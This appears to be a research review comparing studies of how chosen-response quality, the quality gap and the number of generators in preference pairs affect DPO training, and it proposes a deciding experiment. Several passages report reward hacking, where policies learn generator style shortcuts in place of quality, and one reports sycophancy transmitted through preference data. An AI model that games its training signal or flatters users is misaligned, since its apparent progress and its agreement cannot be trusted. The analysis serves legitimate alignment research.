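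The gap also means something different in each study. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by reward score, so the chosen response scored higher even in narrow-gap pairs. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's response as chosen. When the two models are close in ability, the smaller one often writes the better response, so many narrow-gap pairs are labelled wrongly.

GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of labels that preferred a 3B model's response to a 1.5B model's. A rough calculation, assuming that the difference in score between two responses follows a bell curve, suggests that halving the average gap would reduce agreement to 67%, and quartering it would reduce agreement to 59%, not much better than chance. Part of the benefit of wider gaps in Geng and colleagues' data may therefore come from having fewer wrong labels, an effect that Pan and colleagues' design couldn't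 reveal.

Tuning may also have hidden some differences. Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and beta separately for each dataset, then reported the best dataset for each chosen generator, so a poor dataset could get settings that limited the damage. Pan and colleagues used the same settings every time, which is a stricter comparison but may favour whichever data suit those settings. A lower beta should let the policy move further beyond the chosen responses, while a lower learning rate limits how far it moves, so it is hard to predict what would happen if the teams exchanged settings.

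### One chat benchmark or eleven scores

LC-AlpacaEval 2 is the main measure in one study and only one-eleventh of the average in the other. The largest effect of chosen quality that Pan and colleagues found at a constant gap, 8.7 points on this benchmark, would move an 11-benchmark average by just 0.8. Taken separately, the chat scores from Geng and colleagues vary a great deal with the chosen generator:

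| Preference data | Chosen generator's own LC-AlpacaEval 2 | Tülu's after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Several stronger models | 32.8 |

Moving from the 1.5B to the 3B Qwen generator raised the score on this chat benchmark by 20.3 points, but raised the average across the other ten by only 2.5. A wider gap probably doesn't explain the jump, because the 1.5B responses helped less than their gap predicted. Geng and colleagues' own results therefore suggest that chosen quality matters a lot on this benchmark, at least below the model's level. They report only the 11-benchmark average for the 7B to 72B generators, so the chat score may have kept rising after the average levelled off.

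The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant also raised the average score on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by about two points. Making the rejected responses worse hardly changed that average.

The same table is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that chosen responses set a ceiling. Tülu reached 36.5 when trained on their best chosen and worst rejected responses. It reached 36.1 when trained on responses from two small Qwen models, twice the score of the Qwen model that wrote the chosen ones. The prompts, the amount of data and how the models generated test answers all differed, so the near-tie may be a coincidence. Still, a score that high evidently doesn't require excellent chosen responses.

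### When two generators are not enough

Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model, kept the prompts and replaced the responses. The original responses came from many models, and a judge had ranked them. For the replacements, one larger model wrote every chosen response and one smaller model every rejected one. The changes below are averages over IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH:

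| Preference data | Pairs with a longer chosen response | Change in OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original, many generators | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |
| Average of the five pairs | – | −0.14 |

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data. They gained 2.2 points on average from it and lost 0.4 from the response pairs generated by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

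Their explanation is that a fixed pair of generators turns every habit of either model into a clue about the label. Suppose the chosen generator uses some style feature, such as a bold answer line, in a share p₁ of its responses, and the rejected generator in a share p₂. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the response that has it, and guesses when both or neither do. If the two models write independently, its accuracy is

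$$\frac12+\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have the feature, only the chosen response has it in 56% of pairs. The two responses tie in another 38%, and the classifier guesses half of those correctly, so its total accuracy is 75%.

Collecting more pairs from the same generators doesn't change this figure. A low overall figure can also be misleading. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. Across an even mixture of the two subjects, headings don't predict which response was chosen. But a response with headings is the chosen one 90% of the time in mathematics and the rejected one 90% of the time in coding. With a varied pool of generators, a model with a particular habit sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the habit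 is a weaker clue to which was chosen.

Curci and colleagues tested how strong the clues were by training a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K problems. The classifier used 11 formatting features, such as boxed answers, bullet points and the number of LaTeX symbols. It scored a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no difference in length, and every time for another pair.

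This shows only that the model could learn style instead of quality. The formula also gives 75% for a useful feature such as correctness, if one generator answers correctly 80% of the time and the other 30%. Curci and colleagues ran the classifier only on single pairs, so there is no score for the original data to compare with.

The training records are more suggestive. On single-pair data, the share of pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response a higher implicit reward was about 27% higher than on the original data, but benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy found a shortcut to a low loss. They assume that the quality difference between chosen and rejected responses is the same in both datasets, but they didn't measure it. Responses from a 32B and a 0.6B model may be easier to tell apart because one set is so much better.

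### Does adding generators repair it?

If habits of particular generators cause the problem, a larger pool should reduce it even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried this on four models, and the table shows the average gain over seven benchmarks:

| Trained model | Single pairs | Mostly the same generators, mixed | Nine generators, mixed | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
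| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Nine generators helped three of the four models but closed no more than about two-fifths of the distance to the original data. Most of the improvement came on IFEval, and Qwen1.5 4B lost about three points on both GSM8K and a coding test.

The middle column is the cleaner test of variety because it changes the models much less, and there mixing added only 0.2 points on average. The nine-generator version used different models and ranked them in three tiers by benchmark results, so it also changed the quality of the responses. It doesn't fully remove the clues either. Top-tier models never wrote rejected responses and bottom-tier models never wrote chosen ones, so any consistent difference between those two tiers' responses still predicts the label.

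Most of the shortfall therefore remains unexplained. A judge compares the actual responses instead of inferring their quality from which model wrote them, but this difference doesn't seem to account for the shortfall. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best weak dataset, the average score fell slightly.

### Why did it work elsewhere?

The closest comparison is with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger model from the same family. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B to the prompts in its original preference data. It gained an average of 6.1 points on four benchmarks nearly identical to those used for OLMo2-1B-SFT, almost as much as the 7.0 it gained from the original data. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained at most 0.67 points from any single pair. The choice of benchmarks therefore can't explain why only the larger model improved substantially.

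Nearly deterministic sampling, which makes a generator's habits more regular, can't explain the disagreement either. Curci and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, so their generators almost always picked a very likely next word. But Geng and colleagues also describe responses in which the generator always picks the most likely next word.

Length is a more plausible explanation for the Qwen3 pairs, where the chosen response was usually longer, by a median of more than 500 characters. In Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets, the chosen responses were shorter on average, probably in part because some rejected ones ran on until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit their limit, which may have removed examples that would have taught the model not to ramble. Olmo 3's developers avoided the problem of unequal lengths in their chat pairs by capping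 the difference.

The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but their rejected responses may have been too good. They came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained. OLMo2-1B-Instruct solves 67% of GSM8K problems, while OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model being trained, solves 52%. Gemma 2 9B, which wrote the rejected responses in the third losing pair, solves 80%. So DPO was making the model less likely to produce responses that were often better than its own. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did the damage when they paired responses from a 72B model with responses from a 32B or 14B one. In their three main weak datasets for Tülu and their run on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the model that wrote the rejected responses was worse at GSM8K than the model being trained. This explanation is tentative, because Tülu also improved when the rejected responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which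 is slightly better than Tülu at GSM8K. The OLMo 2 pairs also did no harm on average to the four other models that Curci and colleagues trained on them.

The runs also differed in length. Curci and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, compared with at least 3,100 in the other runs, although their batches were four times as large. They found that single-pair data damaged the models at learning rates that suited the original data, so they extended their search to rates as low as 10⁻⁸. Some of the near-zero changes may therefore come from runs that barely altered the model. Longer training at a low rate might have done better, but they didn't test it.

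*Olmo 3* is the hardest success to reconcile with this failure, because its reasoning stage used Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, a pair of generators that did little for OLMo2-1B-SFT. But in *Olmo 3* the generators wrote long reasoning traces, which Curci and colleagues had switched off, and the student was seven times as large. Long traces give the stronger model much more room to reason better than the weaker one, so the difference in quality may have outweighed the difference in the two models' habits. Lee and colleagues also improved a reasoning model with a single pair of generators.

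A model can improve on benchmarks as intended and also pick up the generators' unwanted habits from the same pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the same two Qwen3 models also transmitted sycophancy.

### An account that fits most of the results

No single experiment has tested the following account. It is an inference from all of them:

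- The chosen response must not fall far below what the model already writes.
- The gap must be wide enough for the labels to be reliable and the direction clear. Beyond that, widening it adds little.
- The two sides must differ mainly in quality, not in the habits of particular generators.
- When all this holds, better chosen responses still improve chat quality as judge models rate it. Tests with fixed answers improve less.

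In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the reward model ranked every pair, several models supplied the responses, and the gaps were probably wide enough, so the quality of the chosen responses was the main factor that could still affect the results. Geng and colleagues included gaps so narrow that many labels must have been wrong, and they measured success mostly on tests with fixed answers, so the gap looked decisive. Curci and colleagues used strong models to generate the chosen responses and mostly large differences in model size, but with only two generators at a time, the generators' habits may have affected the results more than the quality of their responses did.

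The Llama and Qwen pairs in the chat table are the hardest results to explain. The two 3B models have nearly the same chat scores (18.7 and 17.8), and each beats its smaller partner by about ten points. By this measure, the two pairs are almost equal in both chosen quality and the gap, yet Tülu ended up 11 points higher with the Qwen pair.

Training on the Qwen pairs also gave a better chat score than training on the Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated the Tülu 3 chosen responses higher than Qwen 3B's. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, the trained model wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues think the benchmark's length correction then lowered its score. That explanation seems unlikely for the Tülu 3 data, where chosen and rejected responses are almost equally long (444 and 441 tokens).

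The lower limit on chosen quality is also vague. Tülu improved, even on chat, when the chosen responses came from the 1.5B Qwen model, which was much weaker than Tülu. The account also doesn't explain the 4.9 points that Pan and colleagues gained by including the model's own responses in one pair out of ten.

*More is Less* (2025) reports another problem, this time in safety training. Models trained on pairs of a chosen response from GPT-4o and a rejected response of their own showed signs of reward hacking, even though such pairs should have good chosen responses and a wide gap. Across the study's datasets, models resisted attacks best when a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. Since GPT-4o wrote one side of every pair and the model wrote the other, the writers' habits may again have revealed which response was chosen. If so, a very wide gap can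 do harm because it usually comes from pairing two very different writers.

### An experiment that would decide

Each existing study deliberately varies one or two of these properties, but others change too. A decisive experiment would need 12 datasets, one for each combination of chosen quality (below, equal to or above that of the model's own responses), gap between chosen and rejected responses (narrow or wide), and number of generators (two or many).

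Tülu-3-8B-SFT is the natural starting model because experiments with it have already produced both answers. The researchers would collect many responses to each of 50,000 prompts, score them along with the model's own responses, and select pairs that match the target scores. The wide-gap and narrow-gap versions should share the same chosen responses. In the datasets with many generators, each model should write as many chosen responses as rejected ones, so that its writing habits can't reveal whether a response was chosen or rejected.

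SFT on each of the six sets of chosen responses would show what imitation alone achieves. Two more controls, one with reversed labels and one with random labels, would separate the effect of the contrast from the effect that any mild training would have. Every dataset should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the judge for the chat benchmark needs to be a different model from the one that selected the pairs. Chat scores and fixed-answer scores should be reported separately.

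The rival views predict different results on specific datasets. If chosen quality matters most, training on chosen responses better than the model's own should work better than training on chosen responses worse than the model's own, even if the first set has a narrow gap and the second a wide one. If the gap matters most, the second set should work better. If the number of generators matters most, the two-generator datasets should do worse even where both quality scores match. Under the combined account, better chosen responses should help mainly in datasets with a wide gap and many generators, and more on chat than on mathematics.

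The experiment would take roughly 10 to 16 days on one server of H100 chips, not counting the time to write and score the responses. This assumes 12 DPO datasets and six SFT controls, with six settings per dataset and three seeds for the best setting. Geng and colleagues report that one such server takes four to six hours for DPO on 100,000 pairs, and two to four for SFT. Repeating the experiment on OLMo2-1B-SFT would show whether single pairs failed there because of the model or the data.
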